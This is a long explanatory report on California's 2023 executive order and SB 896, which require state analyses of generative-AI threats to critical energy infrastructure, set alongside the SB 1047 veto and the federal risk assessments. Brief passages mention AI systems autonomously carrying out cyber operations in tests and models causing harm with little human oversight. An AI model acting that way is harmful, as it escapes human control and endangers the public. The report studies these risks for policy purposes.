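# California's assessment of generative AI threats to critical infrastructure

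## What the 2023 order required, and of which agencies

California's assessment of generative AI threats to critical infrastructure is a set of risk analyses that the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) must carry out for the Governor. Generative AI is AI that produces new text, images, code or other content. Critical infrastructure means systems, such as power, water and communications, whose loss would seriously harm public health, safety or the economy. Governor Gavin Newsom started the work on 6 September 2023 by signing Executive Order N-12-23 (the 2023 order), which gave two centers inside Cal OES until March 2024 to analyze the risks to the state's energy infrastructure. A year later he signed SB 896, which made this kind of analysis a statutory duty of Cal OES.

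The energy analysis is hard to trace because no public copy is known and officials have used different names for it. On the day Newsom signed the order, the California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom Signs Executive Order to Prepare California* listed a "Risk-Analysis Report" without naming the agency that would produce it or mentioning secrecy. Two months later, the State of California's *Benefits and Risks of Generative Artificial Intelligence Report* (2023) called it a "classified joint risk analysis". In August 2026, Newsom announced a cyber defense program that he presented as building on the 2023 order, but the California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom announces new AI cyber defense program* (2026) does not include the energy analysis in its list of earlier steps.

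### The five duties in directive 2

California's *Executive Order N-12-23* (2023) contains seven numbered directives. Most concern how state departments should buy and test GenAI and train their staff to use it. Directive 2 sets out five duties concerning the energy system, most of which the state does not own.

The order's main requirement was a joint risk analysis of threats to, and vulnerabilities of, California's critical energy infrastructure "by the use of GenAI". The analysis had to include threats that could lead to mass casualty events and environmental emergencies, but the order does not define either phrase. It also does not define critical energy infrastructure, so it is unclear whether refineries and gas pipelines count alongside the electricity grid.

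*Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, a study by the AI governance research organization GovAI, gives some idea of scale, though it measures money rather than deaths. GovAI estimates that a grid cyberattack would have to black out around 100 million people, in a country where California has about 40 million, for roughly a week to cause $100 billion in damage. That is four orders of magnitude more disruption than any grid cyberattack on record. GovAI found no single technical obstacle to such an attack. The limit seems to be the capacity to coordinate strikes on dozens to hundreds of targets, and attacks in the $10 billion range look easier. Directive 2 covers those smaller attacks too, because the analysis had to include more than mass casualty events.

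Directive 2 also required a strategy for assessing "similar potential threats to other critical infrastructure". This was a plan for later studies, so the agencies could complete it without analyzing any water systems or telephone networks. The order does not list the other sectors; the federal government recognizes 16 critical infrastructure sectors in all, including energy. The centers had to consult outside experts from civil society, academia and industry "as appropriate", but the order's wording applies this requirement to the strategy. Directive 2 did not require them to consult anyone outside government on the energy analysis.

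Directive 2 required the agencies to give the Governor a classified briefing once they had finished the analysis. It did not require a written report, whereas Directive 1 told a different group of agencies to "draft a report to the Governor". The Governor's office therefore went beyond Directive 2 when it announced a "Risk-Analysis Report".

The agencies also had to make public recommendations, "where appropriate" and without revealing classified information, for further administrative action or work with the Legislature. Newsom required the recommendations to address how to ensure that systems are regularly tested and monitored, so that operators detect and avoid unintended behavior, and how to keep those systems under effective human control.

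The last duty is to keep the analysis and recommendations up to date. They "should" change as the technology, its applications and risk management practices change, and Cal OES chooses the pace of updates.

### Attackers who use GenAI, and operators whose own AI fails

The phrase "by the use of GenAI" does not specify who is using it. The obvious user is an attacker. The preamble to the signed copy of California's *Executive Order N-12-23* lists cyberattacks among the malicious uses that call for guardrails, with a footnote to the Center for AI Safety's web page on the subject. For example, a hacker who has never worked in a substation might get the manual for its protective relays, the devices that trip circuit breakers when a line develops a fault. A GenAI model could explain the manual and draft the commands that open the breakers and black out a town.

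Something similar has since happened in another sector. Axios' *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities* (2026) reported a warning from US officials that hackers were using an AI-generated script against a device that is common in critical infrastructure and played a key role in attacks on American water systems. AI cuts the time and expertise an attacker needs to understand specialized equipment and exploit existing weaknesses, but the experts Axios interviewed did not think it had changed how such break-ins work.

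The utility may be a user too. If its control room relies on a GenAI assistant to summarize equipment logs, and the assistant reports that a transformer is healthy when sensor readings show it overheating, the transformer may fail and customers may lose power without any attack. This second kind of threat grows as operators adopt the technology, and *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) argues that AI is becoming integral to US critical infrastructure faster than anyone can safeguard against the risks.

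The recommendations had to guard against both kinds of threat, but the two subjects Newsom required them to cover fit the second kind better. A utility can test its own assistant for unintended behavior and keep a person in charge of it, but it can't do either with a hacker's model. This interpretation is uncertain because the order does not specify which "systems" it means. If they include the GenAI models themselves, some of the advice would be for the companies that build them.

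Later guidance from the US and Australian cybersecurity agencies shows what recommendations on those two subjects could look like. *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, by CISA and ASD's ACSC, covers the use of AI in the computers and controllers that run physical equipment such as pumps, valves and substations. It advises operators to try an AI system on test equipment first, log its inputs and outputs, and set performance thresholds below which the plant falls back to a non-AI system. The agencies urge caution with any AI that directly influences control, since a problem can escalate before operators notice it. They write that large language models, the technology behind GenAI chatbots, "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in such settings.

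### Who had to do the work

Newsom assigned the analysis jointly to two centers within Cal OES. One, the California Cybersecurity Integration Center (Cal-CSIC), is the state's cybersecurity hub, which Cal OES traces to a 2015 executive order. The Legislature later wrote the center into the Government Code. That section, as reproduced by the legal research site Counsel Stack, directs Cal OES to "establish and lead" the center and lists assessing risks to critical infrastructure among its tasks. Cal-CSIC was therefore already responsible for this kind of work when Directive 2 specified a technology, a sector and a deadline for it.

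The State Threat Assessment Center (STAC) handles threat intelligence. It opened after the attacks of 11 September 2001 to improve information sharing. According to Cal OES's *State Threat Assessment Center* page, one of its three teams coordinates state efforts to identify, prioritize and protect critical infrastructure. STAC is by law a member of Cal-CSIC, and Cal OES's report to the Legislature, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center Expenditures and Activities* (2025), describes how Cal-CSIC connects with that team's infrastructure assessments.

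Directive 2 also includes the Department of Technology, the Military Department and the Highway Patrol, using the words "inclusive of". Cal OES uses the same words in its report to the Legislature to describe the make-up of Cal-CSIC, whose "core four" partners are these three departments and Cal OES. The natural reading is that the three were to take part as partners in the centers, and the order gives none of them a separate share of the analysis. The Highway Patrol was more than a partner at STAC, where a 2009 agreement with Cal OES and the state Department of Justice gave it day-to-day command.

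The Department of Technology was one of three partners in the energy analysis and did not lead the work. Many people think it did, which is understandable given its large part in the rest of the 2023 order. It helps write the purchasing guidelines, keeps the inventory of high-risk uses and sets up the environments in which agencies test new tools. It is also the only state department that the Governor's office named in its release on the day of signing, in connection with those test environments. Its Office of Information Security sits on Cal-CSIC, but Cal OES does not list the department among STAC's members.

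The division of labor is the same in later documents. In the California Governor's Office's *SB 896 Signing Message* (2024), Newsom credited Cal OES with the energy work. Under the California Government Code (2024), as amended by SB 896, Cal OES performs the infrastructure analysis, while the Department of Technology updates a different report.

### Two published documents that are not the energy analysis

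The separate report on benefits and risks, from November 2023, fulfils directive 1, which gave four agencies, including the Department of Technology, 60 days to examine how the state might use GenAI and what could go wrong. It covers GenAI in state government. The proposed uses include translating public documents and summarizing public comments, and the risks fall under eight headings, seven from a federal framework and one on the workforce. The security section warns of threats to "both physical and digital infrastructure", but there it refers to the energy analysis as separate work under the order. The state presented the report as the first major product of the order, four months before the energy analysis was due.

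The other document, the California Department of Technology's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Risk Assessment* (2025), has the more misleading title, because it is a blank form. It is numbered SIMM 5305-F in the state's information management manual. The department first issued it in January 2024, two months before the energy deadline, and lists the 2023 order among the policies behind it. A state agency's chief information officer fills it in when the agency buys, renews or builds a GenAI tool, rating the risk as low, moderate or high and listing the safeguards. A moderate or high rating requires completing a second part.

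The form places a tool used in critical infrastructure in the moderate band, and a tool that informs safety decisions, such as water treatment ratios, in the high band. But each completed form covers one tool in one agency. A private power company has no reason to fill one in, and even many forms together would not show what a hacker could do to the grid. Completed forms are confidential, which makes them even easier to mistake for the secret analysis.

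### Which duties carry a date

| Duty | Deadline | Left to the agencies |
|---|---|---|
| Energy risk analysis | March 2024 | Its form and length |
| Strategy for assessing other sectors | March 2024 | Which sectors, and which outside experts to consult |
| Classified briefing to the Governor | None; it follows the analysis | When to hold it |
| Public recommendations | None | Whether they are "appropriate" |
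| Updates | None | When, and how often |

The March 2024 deadline applies to both the energy analysis and the strategy because it begins a sentence that covers both. The order did not require either to be made public. Only the fourth duty would have made anything public, and it is conditional and has no deadline. The absence of a public document after March 2024 is therefore only weak evidence that the centers missed their deadline, and no evidence that they met it.

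The phrase "where appropriate" can be read in two ways. It could mean that the agencies had to publish whatever they safely could, in which case publishing nothing would need a justification, since general advice on testing and human control is rarely secret. It could also mean that they were free to decide that no public recommendation was appropriate. The text does not require the agencies to explain their choice.

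The duty to provide updates is weaker still. Newsom used "shall" for the other four duties but "should" for this one, and he set no minimum interval, so a single 2024 analysis, never revised, would not clearly breach the order. Outsiders could not sue to enforce any of the duties, because the closing clause disclaimed any right or benefit enforceable against the state, its agencies or its officers. That left the Governor best placed to hold the centers to their deadline.

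## What is known of the energy analysis, and what was made public

No public document shows whether the two centers met their March 2024 deadline. In September 2024, officials still described the energy analysis as work in progress, and there is no known statement that it was finished. The searches and lists below yielded nothing for the other four duties.

| Duty | Public trace | Where the evidence comes from |
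|---|---|---|
| Energy risk analysis | Official statements, no document | Web searches on 6 December 2026 |
| Classified briefing to the Governor | Nothing found | Web searches on 6 December 2026 |
| Strategy for assessing other sectors | Nothing found | Two state lists of GenAI documents, in copies from July and August 2026 |
| Public recommendations | Nothing found | The same two lists |
| Updates | Nothing found | The same two lists |

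Finding no public notice of a classified briefing is very weak evidence that none took place, because such briefings normally aren't announced. The absence of public recommendations from both lists is stronger evidence that none were published, though not proof, since Cal OES could have posted them on a page that neither list covers.

### Frontier model companies and power providers

The Governor gave the fullest account of the work in his signing message of 29 September 2024, six months after the deadline. Newsom (2024) wrote that Cal OES "has been working with frontier model companies to analyze energy infrastructure risks". Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. He added that Cal OES had convened power providers to share threats and security strategies. *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (California Governor's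 Office, 2024), published the same day, stated in the present tense that Cal OES "is working" with the companies.

If that wording is literal, the analysis was still going on half a year after it was due. The centers may have delivered a first version in March and kept revising it, as the order required, or they may have been late. Newsom also directed Cal OES to carry out "the same risk assessment" for water. That suggests an energy assessment already existed, but he could have meant the same kind of exercise.

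It makes sense to involve both groups. An AI company can test how far its model would help someone attack a substation, but it doesn't know which substations matter most. Power companies know their own equipment but have no special insight into what next year's models will be able to do. Neither statement names a company or power provider, or gives a meeting date. It is unclear from them whether the AI companies ran tests for the state or just answered questions. The names may still be public, since a company could have mentioned the work in its own publications.

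Cal OES's report on Cal-CSIC, dated February 2025 and sent to the Legislature that August, may offer another clue. It covers July 2023 to June 2024 and mentions a monthly meeting with "public energy utilities", facilitated by the California Public Utilities Commission. Participants could easily have shared information about threats there, but Cal OES does not connect the meeting with GenAI or the 2023 order. Although the period includes the March 2024 deadline, the report does not mention a finished energy analysis or a briefing on one. It didn't have to, because the Legislature had asked about spending and gaps in Cal-CSIC's capabilities.

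Assembly member Freddie Rodriguez told a Senate committee that Cal-CSIC was conducting the joint risk analysis, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Senate Standing Committee on Governmental Organization*. He gave it as an example of California using AI in emergency management, alongside cameras that detect wildfires, but the order called for an analysis of threats from GenAI, not an analysis made with GenAI. Rodriguez may have been paraphrasing the order rather than reporting progress, so his remark is not strong evidence that the analysis was under way.

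### The Task Force subcommittee

Cal OES's report to the Legislature also contains the only known detail from inside the agency. The California Cybersecurity Task Force, an advisory body that Cal-CSIC runs, revived its Critical Infrastructure Subcommittee to focus on GenAI risk analysis and outreach to particular sectors. In similar efforts, private-sector experts helped assess how GenAI could help attackers and defenders.

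It is hard to tell which of the five duties this served. The Task Force is a voluntary body open to cybersecurity professionals across the state, and Cal OES put its membership at more than 1,400, up from 450. A group that large and open is unlikely to have written a classified analysis. It would be better suited to the strategy on other sectors, for which the order required outside consultation, because its members come from industry, academia and nongovernmental organizations as well as government. If the subcommittee did work on that strategy, it is the closest thing to public evidence of it, though Cal OES does not connect the two.

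By April 2026 the subcommittee's remit no longer mentioned GenAI. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* describes the subcommittee's job as advising on industrial control systems, supply chains, aging equipment and dependencies between sectors. A separate Emerging Technology Subcommittee now covers AI and also supports the implementation of major AI-related state laws. The page names chairs for four of the nine subcommittees, but none for either of these two. They may be inactive, or Cal OES may not have filled in the names.

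### What the state has published under the order

The State of California's *Reports* page listed five reports in a copy of 28 July 2026:

- *Benefits and Risks of Generative Artificial Intelligence Report* (November 2023), under directive 1
- *Building a GenAI Ready State Workforce* (July 2024), under directive 5
- guidelines for evaluating GenAI's impacts on vulnerable and marginalized communities (December 2024), under directive 3
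- an executive summary labelled "EO3c" (February 2025), after the part of directive 3 on procurement and contract terms
- *Supporting a GenAI-ready State Workforce* (July 2025), labelled "EO5b" after part of directive 5

None of them comes under directive 2. The California Government Operations Agency's *Generative AI (GenAI) Executive Order* page, in a copy of 2 August 2026, also has nothing on energy. Its ten entries range from buying guidelines to a showcase for developers of language models. The agency leads the state's GenAI work, but directive 2 gave it no role, so the page may list only documents that the agency helped produce.

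The state often published other work required by the order months after it was due. According to the State of California's *Executive order* (2023), the buying guidelines were due in January 2024, and they came out in March. The guidelines on vulnerable communities were due in July 2024 and are dated December 2024. The criteria for GenAI's effects on the state workforce were due on 1 January 2025, while the matching report is from July. Agencies may have finished this work before they published it, but an energy analysis still under way in September 2024 would fit this pattern of delays.

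SB 896 later required Cal OES to send the Legislature a "high-level summary" of its infrastructure risk analysis every year, according to Public.Law's copy of *Government Code section 11549.65*. Cal OES's *Reports to the Legislature* page, in a copy of 23 August 2026, lists nine reports for 2025, on subjects such as earthquake warnings and school cybersecurity, but no GenAI summary. The law does not mention publishing the summary, so lawmakers may have one that the public has not seen.

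### The argument over secrecy

The basic argument for secrecy is that anyone who stole the analysis could use it to plan an attack. A good analysis of the grid would identify the weak equipment, explain how an attacker with GenAI could exploit it, and estimate the damage.

Secrecy also helps the state get information from power companies, which hold most of the relevant facts. Cal-CSIC depends heavily on what organizations choose to tell it. Cal OES told the Legislature that many infrastructure organizations face legal, regulatory and technical hurdles in sharing cybersecurity information, and that it wanted to build trust with them. Utilities would probably stop volunteering information about their weak points if they expected the state to publish it.

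Some in industry go further and object to the state holding such information at all. In 2025 the technology trade group TechNet led the opposition to SB 833, a bill on human oversight of AI that state agencies use in critical infrastructure. The bill then included a system for reporting AI incidents. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 833* (2025) records TechNet's argument that storing the reports with the state would create a national security vulnerability, since nobody could be sure the state would protect them. The bill's author agreed to drop the reporting system. The remaining provisions would have required agencies to assess their AI systems every year and exempted summaries of those assessments from public-records requests. If TechNet was right, a classified energy analysis is also a risk unless the state guards it well.

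However, many of the people who must fix the weaknesses work outside state government. *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI*, from Georgetown University's research center CSET, warns that AI systems will introduce new cyber threats for infrastructure providers. A small municipal utility that was not at the state's meetings learns nothing from a briefing to the Governor. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from knowing whether an analysis was thorough, thin or never done. The state set itself a higher standard in November 2023, when the California Government Operations Agency (2023) called the state's commitment to transparency "a foundation for ongoing GenAI work and collaboration".

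The two sides are mostly talking about different information. There is a strong case for keeping site names, equipment models and the steps of an attack secret, but a weak one for withholding when the centers finished, what method they used and what general kinds of risk they considered, since classification would not explain silence about those.

### The federal energy assessment

The federal government faced the same choice at almost the same time. On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which gave federal agencies 90 days to assess AI risks in the infrastructure sectors they oversee. With support from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, the Department of Energy worked on its assessment with energy companies and other partners in the sector. The department published a summary on 29 April 2024, three months after the deadline.

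That summary identifies ten broad uses of AI in energy infrastructure and four categories of risk, according to the Department of Energy's *DOE Delivers Initial Risk Assessment on Artificial Intelligence for Critical Energy Infrastructure* (2024). They are:

- unintentional failures of AI, such as a forecasting model that badly underestimates demand on a hot day
- attacks against AI, such as feeding that model false data
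- hostile uses of AI, such as planning a break-in with it
- compromise of the AI software supply chain, for example by hiding malicious code in a component that many utilities install

The wording of the 2023 order covers hostile uses of GenAI and, on a broad reading, GenAI failures. An analysis that followed this wording could easily miss attacks against AI and tampering with the supply chain, because an attacker can do both without using GenAI. Readers of California's analysis would want to know whether the centers included these threats.

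These categories show that a state can publish something on this subject without revealing where to attack. One of the department's planned next steps was to examine whether publicly available energy data could weaken the security of power companies, including when someone analyzes it with AI tools.

The department planned listening sessions for the summer of 2024 and an updated assessment by the end of that year. It is unclear whether the update came out. The order required a new assessment every year, with the second due in January 2025, but President Trump revoked the order on 20 January.

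### What auditors found when they read the federal assessments

A summary this general shows that an assessment exists but gives no basis for judging its quality. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, read all 17 full assessments, which covered the 16 critical infrastructure sectors, including energy, and one subsector. It checked each against six activities drawn from federal guidance. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), published that December, reported that none of the assessments fully addressed all six.

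| Activity | Result for the 17 assessments |
|---|---|
| Document the method | 15 fully, 2 partially |
| Identify the uses of AI in the sector | 17 fully |
| Identify potential risks, including threats, vulnerabilities, likelihood and impact | 16 partially, 1 not at all |
| Evaluate the level of risk, from likelihood and impact together | None fully |
| Identify ways to reduce risk | 16 fully, 1 not at all |
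| Match those measures to specific risks | 7 partially, 10 not at all |

The main omission was likelihood, which only one assessment identified. Without it, the agencies could not determine the level of risk, and GAO thought this was one reason they failed to match measures to risks. The agencies blamed the 90-day limit, the speed at which AI was changing and a lack of data. Their template from the Department of Homeland Security was also at fault, because it left out likelihood and the level of risk. The department revised it in August 2024, but GAO found the new version still did not fully cover likelihood.

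California's centers had about six months, roughly twice as long, but their instructions, in directive 2, also leave out likelihood. The centers could therefore have done everything the order asked and still failed GAO's test.

GAO checked whether each of the six elements was present, but an assessment with all six could still contain wrong numbers. GAO also did not reveal which sectors had which gaps, because that information might be sensitive. Having an outside auditor read everything and report only on the quality of the work is an alternative to full secrecy or publication.

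### One invented risk, worked through the six activities

The following example is an illustration, and every number in it is made up.

1. Method. Analysts interview engineers at three utilities and test two frontier models. They assume that the attacker has no inside help.
2. Use of AI. An attacker uses a GenAI model to understand a utility's control equipment and write commands that open circuit breakers.
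3. Potential risk. The threat is a criminal group, and the vulnerability is a remote connection that only a password protects. The analysts put the likelihood of a successful attack at 2% a year. It would cut power to 200,000 customers for 12 hours, an impact of 2.4 million customer-hours.
4. Level of risk. Multiplying likelihood by impact gives 0.02 × 2,400,000 = 48,000 customer-hours a year.
5. Ways to reduce it. The utility could require a second person to confirm any remote command that opens a breaker, or it could train crews to restore power faster.
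6. Matching. Confirmation acts on likelihood. If it cuts the chance to 0.5%, the risk falls to 12,000 customer-hours a year. Faster crews act on impact. If they shorten the outage to 9 hours, the risk falls only to 36,000, so the utility should start with confirmation unless it costs far more.

A second risk shows why the missing likelihoods mattered. Suppose the utility's AI assistant fails to detect a failing transformer, and 5,000 customers lose power for 8 hours. The impact is 40,000 customer-hours, one-sixtieth of the attack's. But if there is a 60% chance of this in a given year, the level of risk is 24,000 customer-hours, half that of the attack. An assessment that listed only impacts would make the assistant seem hardly worth fixing.

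To judge California's analysis, a reader would need some information that GAO's list does not explicitly include, starting with how much of the risk GenAI adds. If the same group would have a 1.5% chance of success without GenAI, then GenAI accounts for only 12,000 of the 48,000 customer-hours. The reader would also need to know how uncertain the estimate is. If the true likelihood could be anywhere from 0.5% to 5%, the level of risk ranges from 12,000 to 120,000 customer-hours. For mass casualty events, the reader would need to see likelihood and impact separately as well as multiplied together, because the product alone doesn't show how severe an unlikely event would be.

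The date of the estimate also matters because the likelihood depends on what AI models can do, and an estimate from March 2024 would need redoing. In August 2026 the California Governor's Office cited recent disclosures by leading developers that advanced AI systems had independently carried out sophisticated cyber operations in controlled tests.

The state could publish most of this, including the date, the method, a description of the risk as an AI-assisted attack on remote controls, the ratings of low likelihood and high impact, and the recommendation for a second confirmation. It could withhold the names of the substations and the make of the remote-access equipment, which are the details an attacker would want.

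## The Governor's statements of September 2024 and the law he signed

On 29 September 2024, Newsom acted on two AI bills that dealt with threats to critical infrastructure. He vetoed SB 1047, which would have imposed safety duties on the companies that build the largest AI models, and signed SB 896, which requires Cal OES to study the threat. He explained his decisions in a veto message, a signing message and a press release. All three mention the infrastructure work, but they describe it differently and do not clearly distinguish what Newsom ordered from what the law requires.

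### What SB 1047 would have required

Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco wrote SB 1047. The final text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), covered AI models whose training used more than 10²⁶ computing operations and cost more than $100 million. It also covered models made by training one of these further, if the further training used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027, a state agency could have changed the computing thresholds but not the dollar amounts, which would have risen only with inflation.

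Before releasing such a model, its developer would have had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", and hold it back if the risk was unreasonable. The bill counted four kinds of critical harm:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties, or at least $500 million in damage, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that a model carried out or gave precise instructions for
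- casualties or damage on the same scale from a model that acted with little human oversight, in a way that would be a crime if a person did it
- other harms of comparable severity

GovAI's estimate for a week-long blackout implies that one affecting roughly 500,000 people would reach the $500 million threshold, if damage rises in proportion to the number of people affected.

Developers would also have needed a written safety protocol, the ability to shut a model down completely, and a yearly outside audit from 2026. They would have had to report safety incidents, such as the theft of a model, to the state's Attorney General within 72 hours. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the Attorney General could have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, which would be up to $10 million if that computing cost $100 million.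 A new Board of Frontier Models would have had nine members, including an expert in the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

### Three accounts of the same work

In the veto message, Newsom (2024) cited the infrastructure work as an example of policy rooted in "science and fact". He wrote that, under the 2023 order, agencies "are performing risk analyses" of threats to California's critical infrastructure. This most likely refers to the energy analysis in broader terms, although read alone it suggests that several sectors were already under study. In the signing message of the same day, Newsom described work on energy only, and he would hardly have needed to order a water assessment if one had already begun.

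Newsom also claimed in the veto message that "endeavors like these" had led to more than a dozen AI bills he had signed that month. The energy analysis seems unlikely to have led to any of them, since it was secret and apparently still in progress. SB 896 did grow out of the 2023 order, but Senator Bill Dodd introduced it in January 2024, two months before the analysis was due.

In the signing message, the Governor orders "the same risk assessment" for water and then for communications. The scanned copy on his website is partly illegible where it gives the timing. The California Air Resources Board's page about the bill, *2024* (2024), reproduces the whole sentence, which sets the water assessment "in the coming year" and the communications assessment "shortly thereafter". The press release gives the same timing.

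The schedule is vague. The "coming year" could mean calendar year 2025 or the twelve months to September 2025. Newsom told Cal OES to "undertake" the water assessment, which could mean begin it or complete it, and he set no date for delivering the results.

In the press release, the California Governor's Office described this direction as "pursuant to SB 896", which is misleading because the law does not mention water, communications or any date. Newsom wrote more clearly in his signing message that he was "further directing" Cal OES, in addition to signing the bill. The schedule is therefore the Governor's own instruction, and Cal OES would not violate SB 896 merely by missing it.

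The release presented the wider assessment as one of several initiatives that Newsom announced alongside the veto. He also asked three experts, Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Tino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley, to help the state develop "workable guardrails" for GenAI.

### What SB 896 requires of Cal OES

SB 896 took effect on 1 January 2025, according to a Cal OES list of bills (2024). The infrastructure duty is in section 11549.65 of the Government Code. In the version lawmakers sent to Newsom, the California Legislature's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Accountability Act* (2024) provides that Cal OES "shall, as appropriate, perform a risk analysis" of threats that the use of GenAI poses to California's critical infrastructure. The analysis must include threats that could lead to mass casualty events. Cal OES must give it to the Governor, with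 recommendations "if appropriate", and must send the Legislature a high-level summary every year.

The words "as appropriate" could let Cal OES choose when and how to do the analysis, or whether to do one at all. The first reading is more plausible, because the law uses "shall" and because Cal OES can't summarize an analysis it hasn't done. But the law doesn't require a new analysis each year, so Cal OES could arguably summarize the same one twice. Official descriptions of the bill often left out the qualifier, including the Governor's press release and an Assembly floor analysis that CalMatters' *SB 896* (2024) reproduces.

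The law also does not define critical infrastructure, so Cal OES decides which sectors count. SB 1047, which the Legislature passed the same week, defined the term. SB 896 gives Cal OES no power to demand information from utilities or AI companies, and it provides no funding. The Assembly Appropriations Committee had expected the analysis and summaries to cost Cal OES an unknown but "potentially significant" amount.

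Most of the other provisions concern the state's own use of GenAI. For example, an agency that uses it to write to someone about public benefits must label the message and explain how to reach a human employee. In *Governor Signs Sen. Dodd's Generative AI Accountability Act* (2024), a news release printed by the Carmichael Times, Dodd called the law "a big step toward identifying potential problems with generative AI".

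### How the duty changed in the Legislature

Lawmakers amended SB 896 five times. The provisions on infrastructure stayed much the same until the summer of 2024 and then changed twice.

| | January to June 2024 | 3 July 2024 | 19 August 2024 (final) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who does the analysis | Cal OES, Cal-CSIC and STAC | Cal OES, Cal-CSIC and STAC | Cal OES |
| Sectors | Energy, plus a strategy for assessing others | Energy, plus a strategy for assessing others | All critical infrastructure |
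| How often | As often as the three saw fit | Every two years | "As appropriate" |
| Who gets the full analysis | The Governor | The Governor and the Legislature | The Governor |
| Recommendations, if appropriate | Public | Part of the analysis | Part of the analysis |
| Yearly summary for the Legislature | No | No | Yes |

The 10 April version of the bill, the California Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Act* (2024), provided that "if appropriate, public recommendations shall be made", as did the 4 June version. An amendment of 3 July replaced this with a requirement that the analysis itself include any recommendations. It also added the Legislature to the recipients of the analysis, so lawmakers would have seen the recommendations even if the public did not. An August amendment gave lawmakers the summary instead, so SB 896 requires Cal OES to give its recommendations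 only to the Governor.

The reason for either change is unclear. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Accountability Act* (2024) summarizes the July amendments as giving the state's privacy agency a larger role, matching the pilot projects to the budget and clarifying the disclosure rules. That summary does not mention public recommendations. The August amendments followed a vote in the Appropriations Committee, which reviews bills for cost, so saving money is a likely motive. That would explain the loss of the two-year cycle, but not why lawmakers gave up the full analysis, since sending them a copy would cost almost nothing. Secrecy might explain that, but the bill does not mention classified information.

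Unlike the earlier versions, the final law covers every sector from the start, and its yearly summary gives lawmakers a regular chance to ask about the work. However, the August amendments removed the strategy for other sectors, the duty to consult outside experts on it, and the reference to environmental emergencies. Cal OES can still study a cyberattack that spills oil from a refinery without killing anyone, but the law does not single out that kind of threat.

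These cuts did not cancel the 2023 order. A Senate floor analysis, also on the CalMatters page, lists the order's duties, including the public recommendations, as existing law, and SB 896 does not repeal them. A later governor could withdraw the order without the Legislature's consent, so its duties are less secure than those in the statute.

SB 896 passed the Senate 38 to 0 and the Assembly 76 to 0, and no organization registered opposition. The bill requires little of anyone outside state government, which makes the lack of opposition less surprising.

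### The argument over the veto

Newsom objected that SB 1047 singled out AI models by their size and cost and ignored how people use them. He wrote that it did not consider whether a system "is deployed in high-risk environments" and that it would apply strict standards to even "the most basic functions" of a large model.

This argument works well for infrastructure when the operator is the one using AI. A utility creates little danger by writing its newsletter with a large model, but it may create a lot by letting a small model advise its control room. The argument works badly when the user is an attacker, because the state doesn't supervise the settings where attackers use models. The state can then act only through the company that builds the model or the utility that has to withstand the attack.

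Newsom's point about size is more convincing when applied to attackers. He warned that smaller, specialized models might be as dangerous as the largest ones, or more dangerous. SB 1047 would not have covered a hacking model that a company trained from scratch for $20 million, however good it was at breaking into substations.

He also wanted any rules to be based on "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", meaning evidence about what the models can do and how fast that is changing. But he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

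Wiener rejected the suggestion that his bill lacked an empirical basis. In his office's statement, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, he complained that AI companies now faced "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers" and that nobody could enforce their voluntary promises. Taken literally, the first claim went too far, because the Governor's press release lists new laws that make developers disclose information about their training data and help people identify AI-generated content. However, none of the listed bills requires developers to prevent catastrophic harm.

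The electric grid was one of Wiener's main examples. According to KQED's *California Blinks*, he said the question was whether to let large models make it easier to "shut down the electric grid or build a chemical weapon", which he said people were already trying to do. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, a sponsor of the bill, also named an attack on the power grid. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, another sponsor, called the veto a gamble because catastrophic threats might appear quickly.

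The two sides disagreed mainly about whether to wait for evidence before imposing duties on developers. But SB 1047 would itself have produced evidence, by requiring developers to test their models for the ability to cause critical harm and to record the tests in enough detail for others to repeat them. Newsom did not address this in his veto message.

The Governor suggested that other bills dealt with infrastructure, writing that the Legislature had sent him proposals "to regulate AI companies" in response to several risks, including threats to critical infrastructure. Yet the press release describes only one of the signed bills, SB 896, as dealing with critical infrastructure, and its duties fall on state agencies.

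### Whether a risk assessment could do the work of SB 1047

If a criminal group used a new frontier model to plan an attack that cut power to a million people for a week, the damage would be about $1 billion, by the same rough scaling as before. Under SB 1047, the developer would have had to test before release whether the model could help with such an attack, add safeguards, and withhold the model if the risk was still unreasonable. The Attorney General could have sued a developer that ignored these duties.

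Under SB 896, Cal OES can warn the Governor that such an attack is possible and recommend that utilities secure their remote connections, but it can't make the developer run a test, delay a release or report a stolen model.

SB 1047 would not have counted harm that came from information an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, such as a relay manual on a public website. Wiener had also weakened the bill in response to criticism. Gary Marcus, a scientist and critic of the AI industry, told KQED that its value was mainly symbolic.

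Other threats would have been entirely outside SB 1047 but are within reach of an assessment:

- a hacker who uses a cheap, specialized model
- a blackout that affects 100,000 people for a day, which is serious but probably far below $500 million in damage
- a failure of a utility's own AI assistant

Cal OES can study all of these. It can also advise utilities, which SB 1047 would have regulated only if they trained large models or ran large computing clusters. The two bills were compatible, and Newsom could have signed both.

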